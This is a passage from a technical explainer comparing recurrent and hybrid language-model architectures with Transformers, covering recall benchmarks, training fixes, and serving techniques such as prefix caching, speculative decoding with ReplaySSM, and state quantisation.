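Mamba-3 retrieves less than half as many details as the Transformer on FDA but scores within 3 points of it on TriviaQA. The question-answering scores probably make the memory gap look too small. Lindqvist and Orvieto took a set of TriviaQA examples, swapped the original answers for different ones, and replaced the usual prompts with the four words just before the answer in the text. The new prompts raised the Transformer's accuracy from 16.4% to 73.8% and that of a model with Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) from 14.4% to 60.3%. With the original prompts, neither model had relied much on the text, so their scores were similar.

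Few tokens in ordinary text depend on this kind of lookup. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's sample, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare two-token sequence from earlier in the same text. Four recurrent models predicted the other tokens about as well as the Transformer, but their loss on the rare completions was 0.12 to 0.22 higher.

At 4,096 tokens, the needle scores reverse, and the Transformer finds nothing even though its cache still contains the number. Lahoti and colleagues suggest that its rotary position embeddings fail because training never covered positions beyond 2,048. *Fixed State, Long Reach* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that generate text in blocks and were trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, Mamba still found 22% of the needles, while the attention model found none. Recurrent models therefore cope better with texts longer than those they were trained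 on, but a developer can also train a Transformer on longer texts.

Adding attention removes most of the weakness within the training length. Both standard hybrids beat the Transformer on SWDE and FDA. The extra normalisation layer raises the Mamba-3 hybrid's needle score at 4,096 tokens from 9.4% to 96.0% but lowers its FDA score by 13.5 points. Lahoti and colleagues don't have a full explanation and describe the behaviour of hybrids as often unintuitive.

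Beck and colleagues tested a larger purely recurrent model, xLSTM 7B, on RULER, a set of synthetic tests that includes finding items hidden in long texts, answering questions and tracking variables. A version trained on texts of up to 32,000 tokens averaged 20% at 131,000 tokens. It was competitive with the Mamba models and better than the older RWKV-5 and RWKV-6, but Llama 3.1 8B, trained on texts of up to 131,000 tokens, did best. xLSTM 7B therefore keeps some information over very long texts, but far too little to rely on.

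### What a long chain of reasoning has to look up

Retrieval tests measure recall of arbitrary details, which a reasoning model may not need. It does need the problem statement, which is usually only a few hundred tokens long but is difficult to retain for a long time. If a head retains 99.99% of its state at each token, only 5% of the statement's original strength is left after 30,000 tokens, so some heads have to retain an even larger share.

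The model also needs its own earlier results, such as an intermediate formula. These are few compared with the number of tokens in the trace, and the model can store each one as it writes it. Tool outputs are harder to remember, because a coding agent may read 20 files before it finds out which line matters. This is close to the situation in the theorems.

Few studies have directly measured what reasoning models look up. Sliding windows performed poorly in Sadhukhan and colleagues' tests, which suggests that recent text alone is not enough. A few experiments test recurrent models directly.

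Wen and colleagues trained Mamba models and Transformers with up to 2 million parameters on the tree problem. Neither could solve it without a chain of thought. With one, the Transformers did consistently better, and Mamba's accuracy dropped sharply as the graphs grew from 16 to 64 nodes. All the models were almost perfect when they could search the input.

Wen and colleagues also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on HotpotQA, where a question requires facts from two paragraphs. The models read between two and eight paragraphs, then the question, and reasoned in writing before answering. To separate recall from general ability, the researchers used only questions that every model answered correctly when given just the two relevant paragraphs. As they added irrelevant paragraphs, the recurrent model's accuracy fell most, and a hybrid with four attention layers did much better.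 When the relevant paragraphs always came last, adding others barely affected any model's accuracy. The recurrent model could therefore reason with the facts and handle longer texts, but it had trouble retrieving facts from further back.

In a test involving tool outputs, Malach and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and the Transformer Pythia, each with 1.4 billion parameters, to repair a bug that affected several files. In one version of the task, the model printed every file and then wrote all the corrections. Mamba did worse than Pythia in this version and failed on large codebases.

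All of these models are small, and none had the extensive reinforcement learning used to produce today's reasoning models. The experiments show that weak recall can spoil a chain of thought, but not how often this would happen in a large recurrent model with that training.

### When the question comes first

An agent often knows what it is looking for before it opens a file. It could then store only the relevant lines, and even a small state would be enough.

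*Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) tested this idea on two Mamba-2 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models saw a name first, then a phone book, and had to give that person's number. They needed to remember only ten digits, yet accuracy fell steadily as the phone book got longer. Putting the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled one model's accuracy on long phone books.

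Yarden and colleagues traced the difference to the step size, the gate that controls both writing and forgetting in Mamba. They recorded its values at the ten digits when the entry had the "target" label, then used those values in a run without the label. Accuracy rose almost to the level of the labelled version. Multiplying the original step sizes at those digits by a constant brought accuracy close to 100%. The state evidently had room for the number, and the model could read it back.

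The gates respond too late because each layer computes them from its own input. Without the label, nearly ten layers pass before a token's vector clearly shows that the token belongs to the requested entry, and the gates take several more layers to reflect this. Much of the important writing to the state happens in earlier layers. With the label, the vector shows this after one or two layers. A larger state would not remove the delay, so limited capacity explains only part of Mamba's poor recall.

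### Larger states and better training

If the state is too small, developers can enlarge it. At 36 numbers per pair, a layer would need 3.6 million numbers to hold 100,000 pairs. In a model with 32 such layers and 32-bit numbers, the state would take 461 MB. That is far less than Llama 3.1 8B's 13.1 GB cache for 100,000 tokens, but five times as much as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's growing cache at that length. A larger state would also slow decoding, even in a short conversation. *MARCH* (2026) cites several proposals that use sparsity to enlarge the state, which could avoid part of this slowdown.

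Beck and colleagues compared xLSTM models with different numbers of heads, and those with larger states seemed to do better on very long texts. They trained these models on only 160 billion tokens and consider a larger study necessary.

Better training looks more promising, because ordinary training leaves much of the existing capacity unused. Lindqvist and Orvieto gave language models a 2,048-token passage, repeated it exactly, and measured how well they predicted each token of the repetition. The Transformer was right 95.4% of the time and DeltaNet 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than if it had never seen the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, the same model reached 99.8% at that length with a state of the same size, but its accuracy at predicting new text fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

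They then tried two gentler changes to ordinary training. One repeats some sentences later in the same text, which gives the model more practice at recall. The other gives extra weight to tokens that the model predicts much better with the full text than with only the most recent part. Using both for the last 20% of training raised the recurrent models' average score by 18.5 percentage points on SWDE and FDA and by 5.2 on question answering. Perplexity on two language tests rose by 2.0 on average.

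With both changes throughout training, the KDA model scored 48.9% on SWDE and FDA, compared with 52.1% for a Transformer with standard training. The Transformer also improves with recall training, so this result doesn't show that the two architectures perform equally well. The KDA model's average on finding needles rose from 37.2% to 54.4%, which is still unreliable, and the new training made results worse for some combinations of model, prompt and text length. These models had only about 340 million parameters, so it is still unknown whether a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model would benefit as much.

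Poor tuning has also made recurrent models look weaker than they are. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) ran more than 3,000 training experiments on recall and copying. Transformers succeeded across a wide range of learning rates, which control how much each training step changes the weights, but Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range. An influential earlier comparison had tried too few learning rates to be sure of including one that worked for Mamba. With a better learning rate, Mamba solved recall tasks that researchers had thought were too hard for it.

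Tuning doesn't close the whole gap. Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, also searched for the best learning rate for each model. With 32 key-value pairs to remember, Transformers reached 100% accuracy even at a width of 32, while Mamba reached 91% at a width of 256. The Transformers had learned to attach each key to its value as they read. Mamba looked for the association when the query arrived, a method that earlier theoretical work had found to have less capacity.

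### Summaries and external memory

A model can also restate important results so that they stay recent. The HotpotQA experiment suggests this would help, because the recurrent model did well when the relevant facts were recent. A 200-token summary after every 5,000 tokens would lengthen the output by only 4%. However, the model writes each summary from its state, so it can't recover a detail the state has already lost. It also has to recognise which details will matter later.

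External tools don't have that limitation, because the original text remains available outside the model. Malach and colleagues prove that a model with fixed memory can solve any computable task of the kind they study, at any length, if it has suitable training examples and can repeatedly read from and write to an external memory. A single tool call is not enough, because the model still has to hold everything it needs in its state.

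In experiments, Mamba learned to add numbers of up to five digits by moving pointers along the text and reading one digit at a time. It then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. On the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, whose solution grows exponentially with the number of disks, it generalized only from 8 disks in training to 12, where its accuracy was 49%.

The coding task is closer to real agent work. When the models learned to run the program, repair a few files and run it again, Mamba stayed much more accurate than Pythia on codebases larger than the 16 files seen in training. Pythia was better on small codebases when both models had learned from a stronger coding agent's recorded work. The comparison on large codebases somewhat favors Mamba, because Pythia is an older Transformer and was tested on text longer than it had trained on. But the same Mamba model that failed after printing all the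 files at once could handle large codebases when it looked things up as needed.

Storing text outside the model takes little memory. At 4 bytes per token, a trace of 100,000 tokens occupies 0.4 MB, and it doesn't have to be on the GPU. Each lookup takes extra tokens and time, though, and the model has to detect when it needs one. Coding agents already have commands for reopening files. For reasoning without other tools, a model would need to search its own earlier text. Malach and colleagues trained Mamba to do this on logic puzzles with up to 10 steps. It then solved puzzles with 1,000 steps 98% of the time, but its training examples were artificial and demonstrated every search. Wen and colleagues pointed out that no ready-made training data existed for the more general searches in their proof.

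## Does the advantage survive in real serving systems?

Most of the speed comparisons so far gave each model a fixed batch of requests and ran it from scratch. Production servers avoid much of that work. They reuse text they have already processed, share one prompt among many attempts, check several guessed tokens at once and store numbers in fewer bits. Engineers developed these four techniques for Transformers. When Sun explained MiniMax's return to full attention, Sun listed three of them among the problems linear attention still had to solve.

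### Reusing text the server has already read

Prefix caching keeps the KV cache of earlier requests and reuses it when a new request starts with the same tokens. Agents depend on this because without it, the server would have to reprocess the transcript from the start at every turn. The agent described earlier adds 2,000 tokens in each of 50 turns, so the server would process 2.55 million tokens instead of 100,000.

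A KV cache makes it easy to reuse work across requests because its entries never change. If a new request shares only its first 60,000 tokens with an old one, the server can reuse the entries for those tokens. A recurrent layer overwrites its state at every token, so the server can't recover the state at token 60,000 from the state at token 100,000. In a hybrid model, rebuilding the missing state means running the whole model over the text again, which makes the saved attention cache useless too. In an example from *HiState* (2026), the server still has the keys and values of tokens 0 to 5, but its only saved state comes from after token 7, so it has to process all six tokens again.

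If a conversation continues where it stopped, the recurrent model has the advantage. To keep a 100,000-token session ready for its next turn, a server needs 134 MB for xLSTM 7B and 13.1 GB for Llama 3.1 8B. But many requests don't continue where the last one stopped. For example, some chat formats remove the model's reasoning before the next turn, and the server then needs the recurrent model's state from before the reasoning began.

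Servers therefore save copies of the state, called checkpoints, at selected positions. Memory limits how many they can keep. *Marconi* (2024) extended vLLM's ordinary caching policy to a hybrid model with 7 billion parameters and found that a single sequence of 10,000 tokens used 17.4 GB. In Kimi K3, one checkpoint takes as much memory as the attention cache for about 2,000 tokens, so saving one after every 2,000-token turn would double the memory for a session.

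The best positions for checkpoints are fairly predictable. *FrontierReplay* (Wang and Wang, 2026) examined chats, agent sessions, questions about documents and tree search, and found that between 79% and 100% of the reusable tokens belonged to prefixes that ended at the boundary of an earlier turn. For Kimi K3, vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes a policy that always saves a checkpoint at the end of a prompt and can add others at fixed intervals, such as every 32,000 tokens. It also saves one where two requests diverge, but only after the second request has arrived with the same text up to that point.

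Saving a state in the middle of a prompt requires an extra prefill step. Prefill normally leaves only the state after the last token it processed, so the server has to stop at the chosen position and process the remaining tokens separately. In three of Wang and Wang's four workloads, these interruptions raised the number of prefill steps by 44 to 86%. Their system runs prefill without a break and records the inputs to the recurrent layers just before the chosen position. It then repeats only the state updates, which is 6 to 37 times faster per token than running the full model and gives exactly the same state. Compared with other exact methods, the system reduced the median wait for the first token by 16 to 89%.

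*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past* (2026) proposes avoiding most checkpoints by approximately rebuilding the state from recent inputs. Wang and Wang found that this method lowered accuracy by 13 to 17% on texts of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the recurrent layers evidently carry useful information over that distance. *PrefixChain* (2026) keeps the checkpoints but compresses them, since successive states resemble each other much as video frames do.

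### Sixty-four attempts at one prompt

When a model makes many attempts at one problem, a Transformer server can store the prompt's cache once for all of them, while a recurrent model needs a separate copy of its state for each attempt.

*ReplaySSM* (Liou, Nover and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions of Nemotron-3-Super, an NVIDIA hybrid with 120 billion parameters. Each of its 40 Mamba-2 layers has a 4 MiB state, and each of its 8 attention layers stores 0.5 KiB per token in an 8-bit format. The table shows the memory in GiB for 64 attempts with this model and with two hypothetical versions, one with 48 Mamba-2 layers and one with 48 attention layers.

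| Prompt tokens | Output tokens per attempt | Attention only, separate prompts | Attention only, shared prompt | Hybrid | Recurrent only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 13.5 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 131,072 | 8,192 | 204 | 15.0 | 12.5 | 12.0 |
| 1,024 | 65,536 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| 131,072 | 65,536 | 288 | 99.0 | 26.5 | 12.0 |

With the long prompt and 8,192-token outputs, the recurrent model appears to reduce memory use by a factor of 17 if every attempt stores its own copy of the prompt. If the attempts share one copy, the factor falls to 1.25. If they share the long prompt and each generates only 512 tokens, the attention-only model needs 3.75 GiB, while the recurrent model still needs 12 GiB.

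The recurrent model's saving therefore depends almost entirely on how many tokens it generates per attempt. At 65,536 tokens per attempt, the saving is eightfold even with a shared prompt. On a server that shares prompts, constant memory helps much less with many short attempts, like those Paliotta and colleagues tested. But sharing saves memory more reliably than time, because standard attention software still reads the prompt's cache separately for each attempt. Specialised software can read it once for the whole group.

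### Checking drafts and undoing them

In speculative decoding, a small draft model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model processes all the guesses in one pass, as it would in prefill. This pass gives the large model's probabilities at each position, which the server uses to check the guesses from left to right. The server accepts guesses until one fails, discards that guess and any after it, and takes the next token from the large model. With a suitable acceptance rule, the output has the same distribution as ordinary generation from the large model. One read of the large model's weights can therefore produce several tokens.

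A Transformer can also check all the guesses with one read of the KV cache, so speculative decoding reduces the memory traffic that makes long texts slow. When the server rejects a guess, it just ignores that token's cache entries.

A rejected token is harder to remove from a recurrent state than from a Transformer's cache. Reversing the update would require dividing by the forget gate, which magnifies rounding errors and fails where the gate is close to zero. vLLM's conventional method instead saves a full copy of the state after every token it checks. An earlier blog post on *ReplaySSM* reports that, with four tokens per check, these copies cut the maximum batch size to about a quarter.

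Writing the states also takes time. On Nemotron-3-Super with 256 sequences, Liou and colleagues found that the state updates for an eight-token check took 4.66 times as long as those for one ordinary step. Throughput peaked at 9,551 tokens per second with two tokens per check but fell to 5,644 with eight, below the 6,807 of ordinary decoding. Speculative decoding, which reliably speeds up Transformers, could therefore make a hybrid slower.

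### ReplaySSM: writing the state less often

Even ordinary decoding spends much of its time reading and writing the recurrent state. At each step, Nemotron-3-Super's recurrent layers read and write 320 MiB per sequence, while its attention layers read 4 KiB for every earlier token, so the two amounts are equal at 81,920 tokens of context. In measurements with 256 sequences, the recurrent layers took longer than the attention layers until the context reached about 100,000 tokens.

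Liou and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, reduce this traffic by no longer writing the state at every token. Their method keeps an older state S₀ as a checkpoint, together with a buffer of the keys, values and gates of the tokens since then. For Mamba-2, expanding the update gives the current state as

Sₜ = ΓS₀ + Σⱼ gⱼkⱼvⱼᵀ

Here Γ is the product of all the forget gates since the checkpoint, and gⱼ is the product of those after token j. (The value vⱼ includes the step size.) The output is then

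oₜ = ΓS₀ᵀqₜ + Σⱼ gⱼ(qₜ·kⱼ)vⱼ

The second formula doesn't need Sₜ, so the GPU can generate a token without building the new state. Each decoding step works as follows:

1. Add the new token's key, value and gate to the buffer.
2. Read the checkpoint and the buffer, and compute the output from them.
3. If the buffer now holds 16 tokens, combine them with the checkpoint, write the result to memory as the new checkpoint and empty the buffer.

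This method uses the chunkwise training algorithm for generation, and its results match ordinary decoding apart from rounding. For Gated DeltaNet, the buffer stores the difference that the delta rule writes, rather than the value itself.

The buffer also makes speculative decoding simple, because the server stores guessed tokens there and discards rejected ones by moving a pointer back. The next table counts full reads and writes of the state when the server checks four tokens at a time and keeps an average of 3.44, as it did for Nemotron-3-Super. It leaves out the much smaller buffer.

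| Method | State transfers per step | Tokens per step | Transfers per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 1 read, 1 write | 1 | 2 |
| ReplaySSM | 1 read, 1 write every 16 tokens | 1 | 1.06 |
| Speculative, with saved copies | 1 read, 4 writes | 3.44 | 1.45 |
| Speculative, with ReplaySSM | 1 read, 1 write about every 16 tokens | 3.44 | 0.35 |

Liou and colleagues tested four hybrids from the Nemotron-3 and Qwen3.5 families in vLLM. With 256 sequences, the state updates ran 1.46 to 1.80 times as fast, but the rest of the model took as long as before, so complete decoding steps ran 1.20 to 1.47 times as fast. In speculative decoding, the two models with about 120 billion parameters reached about 1.8 times the throughput of vLLM's conventional method. Those tests generated only 256 tokens per request, so attention took up little of the time. With longer outputs, the speedup would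 shrink as the cache grew.

With a single sequence, the method doesn't help. The kernel that updates the state ran at 0.41 to 0.88 times its previous speed, and complete steps ran at 0.96 to 0.99 times theirs. The old kernel used only 9 to 22% of the GPU's memory bandwidth at that batch size, so reducing memory traffic saved no time.

The mLSTM's update has the same form as Mamba-2's. If the method worked as well for the mLSTM, the upper bound calculated earlier for xLSTM 7B would rise from 11,300 tokens per second to about 19,000, nearly matching Llama 3.1 8B's 20,000 for sequences of 1,024 tokens.

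### Rounding errors in a state

Storing the state in fewer bits would reduce both memory use and traffic. A server rounds a KV cache entry once, when it stores the entry. In ordinary recurrent decoding, it rounds the state at every token and then computes the next state from the rounded one. If eₜ is the rounding error at token t, the total error in the state is

Dₜ = αₜDₜ₋₁ + eₜ

Old errors fade only as fast as the layer forgets. If α is always 0.999 and every rounding shifts a number by the same amount in the same direction, the error grows to 1,000 times that amount. The heads that retain information longest, which matter most for long reasoning, accumulate the largest errors.

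Stochastic rounding reduces the problem by choosing at random whether to round up or down. A number three-quarters of the way from one storable value up to the next is rounded up 75% of the time, so the errors average zero and partly cancel. With α at 0.999, independent errors grow to only about 22 times the typical size of one error. When Liou and colleagues always rounded to the nearest value, the states of both Qwen3.5 models overflowed or became undefined by 64,000 tokens at 4 bits and by 128,000 at 8 bits.

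ReplaySSM allows a further improvement because most steps use the checkpoint only to compute an output. The server can keep a coarse copy for those steps and a more precise one for updating the checkpoint. Errors in the coarse copy still affect individual outputs, but they never enter the next state. The table shows the average change in accuracy across the four models, in percentage points. GPQA-Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions. Every low-precision version used ReplaySSM, which rounds the state only once per 16 tokens.

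| How the server stores the state | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-Diamond | Hardest MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bits (accuracy) | 77.6% | 73.7% | 92.3% |
| One 8-bit copy | −0.24 | −1.05 | +0.01 |
| One 4-bit copy | −5.88 | −13.05 | −10.92 |
| 4 bits for outputs, 16 for updates | −0.15 | −2.36 | −0.10 |
| 4 bits for outputs, 8 for updates | −0.40 | −1.77 | −0.38 |

Much of the average loss with one 4-bit copy comes from the smallest model, which has 4 billion parameters and lost between 21 and 42 points on each test. But larger models also lost points on long outputs. On the quarter of GPQA-Diamond questions where Nemotron-3-Super wrote the most (a median of 61,000 tokens), its score fell by 28.2 points with a single 4-bit copy and by 3.4 points with 4 bits for outputs and 8 for updates.

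On a retrieval test with prompts of about 130,000 tokens and short answers, none of these formats changed the score by more than 0.3 points, because the server rounded the state only during decoding. A developer who tested a compressed state only on tests like this one would therefore miss the damage to long reasoning.

Keeping the state as a single 8-bit copy lost little accuracy and took about a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit state. Keeping both a 4-bit and an 8-bit copy takes about 13 bits per number, so fewer sequences fit in memory than with the 8-bit copy alone, but most steps read less data.

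### Support in vLLM and SGLang

Both major open-source serving programs now support all of these techniques for at least some hybrids. vLLM added ReplaySSM for ordinary Mamba-2 decoding in version 0.27.0 and checkpoints inside prefill for Mamba models in version 0.29.0. The checkpoints shortened the wait for the first token by 9 to 25%. Since version 0.20.0, vLLM (2026) has also been able to run a hybrid's prefill and decoding on separate servers, which requires sending both the cache and the state across the network.

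According to LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind SGLang, the program keeps a single index of stored prefixes for full attention, sliding windows and recurrent layers. It stores states in 32 bits by default, with a 16-bit option. SGLang also supports ReplaySSM for speculative decoding with Qwen3.8, but users have to switch it on, according to its documentation. Liou and colleagues report that Z.ai uses ReplaySSM in production for GLM-5.3-Flash and that NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM also includes it.

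In Kimi K3, saving a state for each of eight checked tokens would take about 3.5 GB per request across all GPUs. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that storing the inputs instead takes 1/32 as much memory. Individual steps were no faster, but the memory saved let the server handle several times as many requests at once.

Prefix caching also takes up memory that simple estimates leave out. According to SGLang's documentation, recurrent states, not the KV cache, usually limit how many Qwen3.8 requests can run at once. Each request needs room for one state without prefix caching but five in the usual caching mode, because the server also holds snapshots and spare copies. At 16 bits per number, five Qwen3.8 states take 1.4 GB, as much as the model's KV cache for about 15,000 tokens.

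If xLSTM 7B needed five 32-bit states per request, an H100 could hold 98 sequences instead of roughly 490. That is still seven times as many as it could hold for Llama 3.1 8B at 32,768 tokens. A server that runs long reasoning on unrelated prompts could turn off prefix caching to avoid the extra states and hold roughly 490 sequences again.

### Throughput and prices

Speculative decoding now works well for hybrids that serve one user at a time. It increased vLLM's generation speed with Kimi K3 from 118 to 370 tokens per second on 16 GPUs. LMSYS reports an increase from about 113 to 423. For Qwen3.8, LMSYS (2026) reports 346 and 378 tokens per second with two draft models. These figures show that recurrent layers no longer prevent fast generation, but they don't show that a hybrid is faster than a Transformer of the same quality.

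Speculative decoding helps less as a server fills up, because checking a wrong guess then takes time from other requests. In ordinary chats with Kimi K3, the server typically rejected five of every eight tokens it checked. With 256 sequences, LMSYS raised throughput by 68% by checking only the more promising guesses. SGLang's high-throughput settings for Qwen3.8 turn speculative decoding off. Recurrent layers save the most memory in large batches, where speculative decoding helps less, so an operator can't simply multiply the two speedups.

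The measured throughput advantage is much smaller than the memory calculations suggest. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' matched hybrid finished large sets of reasoning attempts only 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast as the Transformer. Mamba-3's lead was roughly sevenfold, but no test established that the compared models were equally accurate. EKA-1's lead varied greatly with the serving program.

Prices are harder to interpret. vLLM (2026) estimates that Anthropic charges 14.6 to 106 times as much for Opus 5 as it costs to serve DeepSeek V4 Pro, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3. Of those three models, only Kimi K3 is a hybrid. Anthropic's price also includes its profit, while the figures for the other models are only the cost of running them. To measure the saving from recurrent layers, an operator would have to serve equally accurate models with and without them, on the same hardware and traffic, and let both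 use shared prompts, speculative decoding and compressed memory.
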